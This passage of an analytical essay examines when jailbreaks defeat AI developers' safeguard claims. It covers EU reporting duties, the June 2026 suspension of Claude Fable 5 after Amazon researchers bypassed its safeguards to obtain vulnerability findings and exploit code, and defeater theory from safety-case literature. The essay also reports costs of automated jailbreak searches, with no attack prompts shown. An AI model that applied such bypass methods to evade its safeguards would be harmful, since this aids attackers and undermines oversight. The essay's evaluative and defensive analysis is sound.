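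But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, and the developer's month starts when it identifies the growing risk, so it would have about two months to notice. If it missed the jailbreak for a year, as in the exposure example, the risk would have been above the threshold for about nine months before anybody started to respond. The continuous tests are supposed to prevent this, assuming the developer's testers are more skilled than the average novice and have at least the same resources. That is reasonable for novices in general, though a novice could still get a private jailbreak from a more skilled friend.

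The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt a project or when they start. A widely publicised universal jailbreak might well attract people who would otherwise never have tried, so the risk would rise sooner. A month would also be too slow for harm that someone could cause within days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. Their timetable is therefore less applicable to hacking, where a single session with a capable model might be enough to cause harm.

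The larger objection is that experts have to estimate how many people would attempt mass harm, how long they would persist and how often they would succeed, with few real cases to learn from. Anthropic refused to set a numerical target for this reason. Clymer and colleagues agree that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They suggest cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

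Their best idea, committing in advance to a threshold for review, still holds despite this objection. In the example, the developer tracks the number of days that testers need, which it can measure. Even if it had little faith in the estimate of 0.1 successes a year, it could commit to a review at 70 days, and this would still stop it from lowering the standard after a bad result. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* makes a similar case for thresholds on measured effectiveness, which would let developers make transparent decisions about release and access.

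A developer should probably add a second limit on how long real jailbreaks go undetected, since the number of days testers need doesn't measure that. For instance, it could commit to a review whenever it finds that a universal jailbreak had been in use for more than 30 days. Both limits are simple enough for an outside auditor to check.

### The European duty to update a model report

These proposals are voluntary, but developers in the European market also have legal duties under the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance another way. The code's safety and security chapter covers the Act's four duties for providers of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate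 their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

A company that follows the code submits a Safety and Security Model Report before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, this report covers the risks, the safeguards and any outside evaluations, and the company must update it as the risks change. If the risks become unacceptable, the company must take immediate corrective action.

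The duty to update a report requires a company to argue again that its safeguards are adequate. If a company patched a serious jailbreak but left a report saying that such jailbreaks were extremely hard to find, its justification would be out of date. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly for the EU's rules, applies the duty when something has "materially undermined" the company's basis for accepting the risk. The company judges first what counts as material, so the duty has the same weakness as the companies' own frameworks, although a regulator may later disagree.

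The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), also has companies recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. Under the code, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced methods. This standard could matter after a jailbreak even if the company's safeguards haven't changed. When FAR.AI's fixed attacks defeat one company's model but fail on its competitors' models, that company will find it hard to argue that its safeguards match the state of the art.

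The code has precise deadlines for serious incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises them:

| Stage | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First report to the authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Updates | Every 4 weeks until the company resolves the incident |
| Final report | Within 60 days after that |

The company has to describe the harm, who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and how the company corrected it. The root-cause analysis should explain why the safeguards allowed the incident and why staff didn't stop it sooner, so it requires more than a patch.

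These deadlines apply only after an incident, and the required details concern harm that someone has suffered. If a bounty participant privately reports a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, there may be no serious incident to report, even though the jailbreak could be strong evidence that the safeguards are inadequate. That would leave only the company's duty to update its model report. If the same jailbreak were first discovered through an attack, the authorities would hear about it within days.

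## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's newest public model went offline for all users because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and knew of no harm from it. The US government disagreed and issued an order under export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. The order therefore came from outside Anthropic's safety framework.

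### The claim at release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request about hacking or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

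In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards had to withstand "sustained and sophisticated attempts" to bypass them, because criminals could make money from what the model can do. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

SC Media reports two of the results that Anthropic published with the model. In one test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a hacking task and could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but found two that worked on particular tasks.

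Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that people could find narrow jailbreaks, and wrote at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. Another narrow bypass would be consistent with what Anthropic had said, unless such bypasses turned out to be much more common than the tests suggested. At the bounty's rate of one per 500 hours, 10,000 users who each spent an hour would find about 20, if they were as skilled as the bounty's participants. Anthropic therefore had reason to expect a few reports in the first days.

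VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that one researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have bypassed the safeguards and obtained harmful material about hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems. Until after the suspension, Anthropic had not published its detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right about the hacking material.

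### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls US officials about a report in which its researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. Eastern Time | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
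| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Much of this chronology comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources. At least five other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

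The Commerce Department imposed the export controls, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. They barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models online.

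Nationality is a poor guide to who might misuse a jailbreak. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a foreign engineer repairing a hospital's software. The order would make more sense if officials were mainly worried about hostile states, but Axios reports that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

### What the bypass produced

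Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from the day of the shutdown, described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and previously known. It did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June.

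Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic named, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 matters most because requests blocked on Fable 5 go to that model. Bypassing Fable 5's safeguards is dangerous only to the extent that it gives access to abilities Opus 4.8 lacks.

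But Amazon's tasks were too easy to show whether the technique did that. If even Haiku 4.5 can write the demonstration, a jailbroken Fable 5 can too, whether the technique unlocks all of its hacking ability or a small part. A better test would use the same technique on problems that weaker models often fail, and Anthropic has suitable ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a test of building exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and the weaker Claude Opus 5 in 52.4%.

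Anthropic states that Amazon's technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but describes no test of this kind. Its published evidence is good support for the view that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing dangerous, but much weaker support for the view that nobody could have obtained anything dangerous with the same technique.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case against the shutdown had four premises:

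1. The bypass was narrow. It unlocked one kind of behaviour, not a wide range of hacking abilities.
2. It gave attackers nothing that they couldn't get from other public models.
3. No developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks.
4. Fable 5 had further layers of defence, including monitoring to detect successful attacks and shut them down quickly.

Anthropic concluded that its strategy remained sound and that a narrow potential jailbreak should not cause the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the government would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models if it applied the same standard to every company.

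The first premise depends on a single report of what one group of researchers obtained. Anthropic places that material within the safety margin, the buffer of probably harmless requests that its classifiers also block. Finding easy vulnerabilities fits this description well, but the exploit code fits it less well because Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic could reply that such a simple demonstration helped nobody, but that reply relies on its comparison with weaker models to show that the bypass was minor. If that comparison doesn't establish what else the technique could obtain, the claim that the bypass was narrow is uncertain too.

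AISI's testers had broken every system they tried, which is strong evidence that no model is immune to jailbreaks. A jailbreak alone therefore doesn't prove that a model's safeguards are inadequate. But badly protected models can be jailbroken too, so the fact that no model is immune doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards were strong enough for a model with Mythos 5's abilities.

On monitoring, Anthropic said it required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, which was unpopular but let its staff investigate jailbreaks. It gave no detection rate and didn't say whether its monitoring had flagged the Amazon researchers' work before the government heard about it, which would have been a useful test of this premise.

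Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said that this order met none of those conditions.

### What is known of the government's reasons

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak. The government does not appear to have published a technical analysis, so most of what is known comes from Axios' unnamed sources.

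Some of their reasons concerned the model. They said Amazon's report showed that its researchers had gained access to parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. An administration official added that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was irrelevant. Officials could reasonably worry about any bypass of such a capable model's safeguards, even one that had so far produced only harmless answers, because they did not yet know what else it could produce.

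That is a good reason for a short pause while somebody runs tests, but it becomes less convincing as the results come in. It also doesn't explain why the government withheld the details from the company best placed to run those tests. It does partly address Anthropic's warning about a halt to all releases, since the official wanted only models at Mythos' level or above to go through the administration.

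Other reasons concerned Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" in handling the release. The source said "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Anthropic argued that the bypass justified neither step, so the government may have objected to the company's response as much as to the jailbreak.

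The two sides' accounts are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's source says the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat, and a company can't patch a bypass that nobody has described to it. But officials had already been talking to the company for hours, and by the evening Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique. The criticism of Anthropic's response depends on when it first knew enough to act, which is unclear.

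### Interested parties and no neutral arbiter

Almost everyone who gave an opinion on the bypass had a stake in how it was judged. Anthropic had lost its best public model. The administration had a long-running dispute with the company over what its models can do and how people may use them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. That makes its alarm more credible, but Amazon would not discuss what it told the government.

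Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, gave the most specific outside criticism. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In her view, the researchers had received the kind of help that ordinary defenders ask for and that every AI model needs to be able to give. Unlike most commentators, Moussouris had read the report, but Anthropic had given it to her.

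Another person told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. If so, the order could affect later decisions about safeguards even if officials were wrong about this bypass. A developer that fears a sudden shutdown has reason to block more requests and to keep quiet about jailbreaks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, was the closest thing to an arbiter. Tom's Hardware reports that it reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both are "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, which ordered the shutdown while the earlier safeguards were in place.

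However, Anthropic relayed this opinion without any test results, and CAISI belongs to the same department that imposed and lifted the controls. Strong safeguards may also be insufficient for an exceptionally capable model. An independent laboratory could have settled much of the dispute by trying Amazon's technique on tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do. It could have published the success rate without revealing the technique.

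### The repair

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It gives no figure for altered versions of the technique. In the 2024 rapid-response experiment, retrained classifiers did worse against altered attacks than against familiar ones.

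The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive.

Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the repair barely hindered attackers, and it mainly inconvenienced programmers and helped get the model back online. If the technique could have done more than Amazon's report showed, the repair closed a real gap. Anthropic had good reason to make the repair in either case, so making it wasn't an admission that the bypass was serious.

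The suspension lasted almost three weeks, but its length is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can patch a jailbreak. Ending it required the government's consent as well as a working classifier, and Anthropic didn't say when the classifier was ready.

### The new commitments

Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners expanded early access to both the models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff helping them test.
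- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them independently.
- It will set up dedicated teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

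It also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, began creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and started work with Amazon and others on the severity scale. It promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, and much of the harm would have happened by then.

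With these arrangements, Anthropic and officials should at least see the same evidence the next time a company reports a bypass. The promise to share repaired safeguards for independent testing is particularly useful because it covers retesting as well as patching. But Anthropic did not say which jailbreaks would make it reconsider a decision to release a model, or when it would take a model offline itself. Its announcement also does not mention any government promise to show a developer the evidence before ordering a shutdown.

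### Did Anthropic reopen its decision?

Anthropic reviewed the bypass but does not appear to have reopened its decision that Fable 5's safeguards were adequate. On 12 June, within hours of receiving the order, it stood by its strategy and called the episode a misunderstanding. Over the next two weeks it examined Amazon's report, ran the tasks on other models, trained a classifier and had CAISI test the result. Apart from CAISI's tests, this work concerned one technique. Anthropic patched the bypass, argued that it didn't need to do more, and published no new estimate of how much effort a jailbreak of Fable 5 takes or how many narrow ones to expect.

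That response was defensible if the jailbreak was truly minor, since Anthropic's launch claim had allowed for narrow ones. But Anthropic itself judged the bypass to be minor, based on evidence that did not test how far the technique could go.

Anthropic's policies also gave it little reason to do more. The four threat models in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic assesses hacking under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements such as California's and the European Union's. That framework has two tiers of cyber risk. In September, Anthropic placed the newer Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier and wrote that it had "chosen" to deploy additional protections against hacking. If the same was true of Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could see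 the bypassed safeguards as an extra precaution.

The August 2026 Risk Report covered February to July, which included the suspension. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic raised its risk rating for two of the four threat models but cited reasons other than the suspension. It attributed one increase to the missing classifiers on contractors' chats and the other, for misaligned models, to incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

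### What changed by September

Anthropic later changed what the safeguards cover, mostly by loosening them. On 7 August it announced a narrower biology classifier, which in its tests passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, which lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers.

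Much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do was find vulnerabilities in source code, so a tester who repeated their work on Fable 5.1 would mostly not be bypassing a safeguard. This is consistent with Anthropic's view in June that the behaviour was harmless. It also makes records from before and after September hard to compare. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to the new rule. The figure therefore reflects both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive policy.

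Anthropic also relaxed the data retention it had cited in its defence. It plans to store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention. If Anthropic later discovered a jailbreak, it presumably could not search those customers' past conversations to see who had used it. This change weakens one of the four premises from June and is a better reason for a fresh review than Amazon's bypass was.

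Anthropic's claim about jailbreaks also changed. In June, it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In the September system card, it says that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, and gives the example of a jailbreak that is universal on a highly capable model and also easy to find and to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work to find might not qualify. The September statement could therefore be true even if the June one no longer were, though nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic was hiding such a jailbreak.

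Outside testers provide better evidence about universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI found none on Fable 5 in July using fixed attacks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, found none on Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours of testing and more than 6,500 requests. In four sessions its testers did end up with a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. When it made a similar argument about Amazon's bypass in June, it had run the weaker models on the same tasks, but it reports no such comparison for Fable 5.1.

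No confirmed universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Anthropic said on 1 September that it had found no critical one, but that statement doesn't cover the three months since.

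## When a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguard claim

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned a narrow bypass. Even if Amazon's researchers had found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic and the government would have had no rule for deciding what it proved. Anthropic later wrote that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. Developers also have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak makes a safeguard claim false. Philosophers and safety engineers have studied the more general problem of how new information can defeat an argument that used to be good.

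### Three kinds of defeater

Most arguments give good reasons for a conclusion without guaranteeing it. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) calls such reasoning defeasible, because a person can be justified in a belief and later lose that justification. In his example, an object's red appearance is a good reason to think it is red, until the observer learns that red lights are shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so. Pollock calls the information about the lights an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false.

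*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) applied these ideas to safety cases and included a third type from Henry Prakken, the undermining defeater, which shows that a premise is false. Their short later paper, *Eliminative Induction*, illustrates all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The last column below applies them to a claim that a developer might base on a bug bounty, that finding a universal jailbreak takes skilled people hundreds of hours.

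| Defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | The jailbreak claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | A student finds a universal jailbreak in an afternoon |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Tweety is too young to fly | The testers worked by hand, but attackers now have automated tools |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The testers attacked a different version of the classifier |

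Only the student's discovery shows that the jailbreak claim is false. In the other two cases, the claim may be true, but the bounty no longer supports it.

Safety engineers look for undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even when a test has gone well. Goodenough and colleagues discuss a medical device whose logs show no keypad errors by users. The logs would be weak evidence if there had been too few trials, or if the users or conditions had been unusual. Similarly, when testers in a bounty program find no universal jailbreak, they may have worked too few hours, differed from real attackers, or been barred by the rules from methods that attackers would use.

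Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting the doubts removed. They list six doubts about the keypad, remove four, and write the result as 4|6, which is a count and doesn't mean the claim has a two-thirds chance of being true. They care mostly about the two remaining doubts, that the users might have been unusual and that the conditions might have been. They accept that nobody can list every doubt, so a safety case is always open to revision.

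### False, unsupported or still standing

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, treats defeaters, which are doubts about a claim. Until someone investigates a defeater, the claim it concerns counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on that one, up to the main claim. This applies even if nobody has shown that the doubt is correct.

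The developer then investigates, and the case stands if the doubt is wrong. If the doubt is right, the developer has to change the case, and perhaps the system, unless it judges the flaw insignificant enough to accept as a residual risk and explains why. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI and recommends a quick way to deal with weaknesses found after release, starting with the most significant.

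One way to answer a defeater is to defeat it in turn. When a developer hears of a universal jailbreak, it has three main replies of this kind:

- "We closed it in time."
- "The answers don't help anyone cause harm."
- "People can get the same help elsewhere."

We get four answers to the question of when a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguard claim, one by accepting none of these three replies and three by accepting just one of them. Real documents usually mix these answers, but the answers are easier to judge separately.

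### Any working universal jailbreak

On the strictest view, a working universal jailbreak makes the developer's safeguard claim false, however quickly staff fix it. The developer claims that realistic attackers cannot consistently get dangerous help from the model, and the jailbreak lets an attacker get such help consistently.

This answer is a hypothetical position that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI holds. Anthropic explicitly rejected the idea that its safeguards had to be 100% effective.

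The best objection is that no model could pass. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that AISI's testers broke every system, but they needed about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. A rule that treats both results the same ignores a large difference in protection. The 2025 standard was also only that attackers were "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently, and unlikely things do happen. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, an example Pollock also discusses, each ticket is very unlikely to win, but one winning doesn't show that the odds were wrong.

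A defender can reply that someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, unlike a lottery winner with a winning ticket, so the first success may change the odds for everybody else. The defender can add that defeating the claim need not mean withdrawing the model. Pollock separates deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. A doctor whose evidence points equally to two diseases should admit that before deciding whether to treat either. Likewise, a developer could admit that its claim was false, keep the model online for now, and write a more modest claim.

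This reply makes the strict answer coherent but not very useful. If testers can break every model, the claim is almost always false, and finding it false again does little to help a developer decide what to do.

### One left open too long

Anthropic's 2025 standard comes closest to this answer. It required the company to fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in danger, and its forecast allowed for some days when a universal jailbreak would be public. In June 2026, Anthropic said it aimed to find major jailbreaks with its partners and fix them before malicious actors could use them.

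The argument needs three premises:

1. An attacker needs the model's help for weeks or months.
2. The developer notices the jailbreak.
3. The developer closes it before the attacker has received enough help.

The main weakness is how the developer measures time. If the clock starts when staff notice a jailbreak, one they never notice never counts as patched late. A developer with poor monitoring would then defend its claim more easily than one with good monitoring. An attacker also keeps every answer obtained before the patch, so someone who collects twenty answers in one evening may not need the jailbreak again.

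The developer can address much of this by measuring repair time from the first known use, which staff can look for in stored conversations, and by setting a shorter limit for subjects where harm comes quickly. These changes make a repair deadline workable for weapons projects, but they help less with hacking, where no realistic repair may be fast enough.

### One that gives real uplift

On one view, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguard claim only if it gives an attacker significant uplift over a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 tools in Anthropic's Safeguards Report. Developers build safeguards to prevent harm, and a jailbreak that produces useless answers causes none.

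Anthropic and Clymer et al. both include uplift in their arguments, but they also consider how long a jailbreak remains available.

It is hard to know whether a new jailbreak gives uplift. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it needed more research on this, and its own small trial was inconclusive even for one jailbreak. A proper trial takes time, and meanwhile staff have only transcripts to judge by. If the developer may assume that there is no uplift until somebody proves otherwise, it can maintain its safeguard claim simply because it doesn't know whether the jailbreak gives uplift.

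Assurance 2.0 suggests a good reply, which is to shift the burden of proof to the developer. Once the jailbreak raises a doubt, the safeguard claim stays unsupported until the developer has evidence that the jailbroken answers don't help with misuse. This also gives the developer a reason to have experts and test questions ready in advance, so that it can get a first result within days.

Even a jailbreak with no uplift can matter. If the developer argued that finding any universal jailbreak takes hundreds of hours, and someone finds a useless one in an hour, that part of the argument is in doubt because the next person may find a better one just as quickly.

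### One that adds to what other models offer

The most lenient answer compares the jailbroken model with other AI models. It depends on three premises: that a release is dangerous only to the extent that it increases the total risk, that an attacker who can't use this model will use another, and that some other model gives the same help at least as easily.

Anthropic argued along these lines in its statement on the day of the Fable 5 shutdown. It wrote that the jailbreaks reported to it were either benign or minor findings with "no Mythos-specific uplift", and that other models could do the same work. Its 2025 policy had also compared the model with other available tools, and OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards when a rival releases a less protected model. But neither company has said that such a comparison alone settles whether safeguards are adequate, so the general rule here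 is an extrapolation from their arguments.

An obvious objection is that a developer's claim would then depend on how badly other companies protect their models. A defender can answer that attackers can choose among models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so the industry's security depends greatly on the weakest models within reach. If that is right, strengthening the best-protected model may prevent little harm. But this is a reason for companies to improve the weak models, and it doesn't show that the strong model's safeguards still work.

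### Six cases

The differences between these answers are clearest in specific cases, and the six below are simplified. Suppose the developer has written in advance that no universal jailbreak should stay open for more than 30 days.

- **Private and fixed.** A paid tester finds a universal jailbreak in 50 hours and tells only the developer, which closes it in ten days. Nobody has tested how useful the answers are.
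- **Public for six weeks.** Anyone can find the jailbreak and use it. Experts judge its answers nearly as good as an unguarded model's, and no other available model gives comparable help.
- **Found for under $300.** An outside laboratory finds the jailbreak by automated search. The developer closes it in a week. The laboratory recorded only that the safeguards failed.
- **Third of a family.** The developer has patched two versions of the same technique, and testers then find a third. Each version stays open for ten days. Nobody has tested the answers.
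- **No better than a free model.** The jailbreak is broad, but a free model gives the same help. Both go well beyond the tools of 2023. Staff give the jailbreak a low priority and leave it open for two months.
- **Misuse with no bypass.** An attacker causes serious harm after asking only questions that the safeguards allow.

The last column of the table names which of the five premises in Anthropic's 2025 case each event hits.

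| Case | Any jailbreak | Open too long | Real uplift | Adds to other models | Premise it hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private and fixed | False | Stands | Unsupported | Unsupported | Jailbreaks weaken the answers (in doubt until tested) |
| Public for six weeks | False | False | False | False | Staff close them in time |
| Found for under $300 | False | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Jailbreaks are hard to find |
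| Third of a family | False | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Staff close them in time |
| No better than a free model | False | False | False | Stands | Staff close them in time |
| Misuse with no bypass | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Other routes are less likely |

If a developer accepts all three replies and needs only one to succeed, its claim is false only in the public-jailbreak case. In the cheap-search and repeated-patch cases, the developer would still have work to do before it could say its claim holds.

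The private jailbreak should surprise only someone who expected no universal jailbreaks. It took 50 hours to find and ten days to close, both in line with what Anthropic expected. Its discovery would be mild evidence that the bounty works.

The cheap jailbreak is more serious than the week it stayed open suggests, because the same search can find others. FAR.AI's random search found 18 universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average cost of about $278 each. If the developer blocks only one of them, the average cost rises to about $294. To raise it to $14,000, the developer would have to stop about 98% of the attacks that work. For Grok 4.5, FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for hacking at $24. Repairing one jailbreak quickly is therefore little evidence of how often new ones will appear.

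A third jailbreak from the same family weakens the evidence from the two earlier repairs, because it shows that staff had closed only two versions of a weakness they had reason to believe was gone. Suppose the three versions appear on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May, and none stays open for more than ten days. The developer could count these as three short openings, or as one weakness that lasted 71 days, from 1 March to 11 May. The 71-day count may be too harsh, since the technique didn't work for everyone throughout that time. But anybody who understood the technique might have been able to revive it, so the developer can't rely on the separate counts either.

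For the free model, the disagreement comes from the developer's decision about priorities. Staff left the jailbreak unfixed past the 30-day limit because it added nothing to what people could already get. The developer could avoid this disagreement by writing down beforehand whether the limit applies to jailbreaks it considers minor.

All four answers are about jailbreaks, so none covers misuse that happens without one. The broader 2025 standard required robustness to persistent attempts at misuse by any method, so a serious case could rebut the claim directly. Anthropic considered this route unlikely. In its tests before the release of Claude Opus 4, the classifiers blocked 72.3% of the questions in a test of practical virology knowledge. Anthropic didn't expect to block them all, because the test leaves out clearly hazardous information, so the figure doesn't show that the safeguards failed.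 It does show that a patient attacker could get many advanced questions past the classifiers without a jailbreak. A developer needs a separate trigger for this kind of misuse.

### A claim that nothing could refute

The jailbreak that stayed public for six weeks could still be consistent with Anthropic's forecast, which allowed public universal jailbreaks on up to 20% of days. Six weeks is 42 days, or 11.5% of a year, so the forecast would have come true if nobody found another one that year. The share would be about 46% over the three months in which it happened. Anthropic didn't say what period to use, so after the event a defender could pick the year and a critic the quarter.

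Any safeguard claim that allows for jailbreaks and repairs can become compatible with anything that happens. If staff fix a jailbreak quickly, the developer can say that the system works as planned. If the repair is slow, it can say that it expected a few difficult cases, and if several jailbreaks appear at once, it can promise another layer of defence. Each reply may be reasonable, but if the developer always has one available, customers and governments learn nothing from its claim about how safe the model is.

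Bloomfield and colleagues compare the role of defeaters in a safety case to falsification in science, where a theory becomes more credible by surviving tests it could have failed. They advise developers to look for doubts deliberately to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence for what one already believes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) likewise treats the search for defeaters as essential to judging a safety case. The search is effective only if someone has specified what would count as a defeater.

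Anthropic's Safeguards Report comes close to doing this. It names three developments that might lead Anthropic to add stronger defences: "excessive public exploits", "minimal effort required to jailbreak models" and "difficult-to-patch vulnerabilities". These correspond well to the public jailbreak, the low-effort jailbreak and the third jailbreak from the same family. But Anthropic gives no figures for "excessive", "minimal" or "difficult", so it can decide what they mean after seeing the evidence.

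A developer could turn such a forecast into a test with a little arithmetic. Suppose it expects public universal jailbreaks on 10% of days and takes ten days to close each one. It then expects one every 100 days, or *λ* = 3.65 a year. If they appear independently, the chance of seeing at least *k* in a year is

P(*N* ≥ *k*) = 1 − Σ e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*i* / *i*!, summed over *i* from 0 to *k* − 1

For *k* = 8, this is about 3%. If the forecast were right, eight or more public jailbreaks in a year would be unlikely, so the developer could commit in advance to reopening its claim at eight. At the upper end of the forecast, where jailbreaks are available on 20% of days, the threshold would be 13. The choice of which end to test makes the claim much easier or harder to refute, which is a good reason to choose before the year begins.

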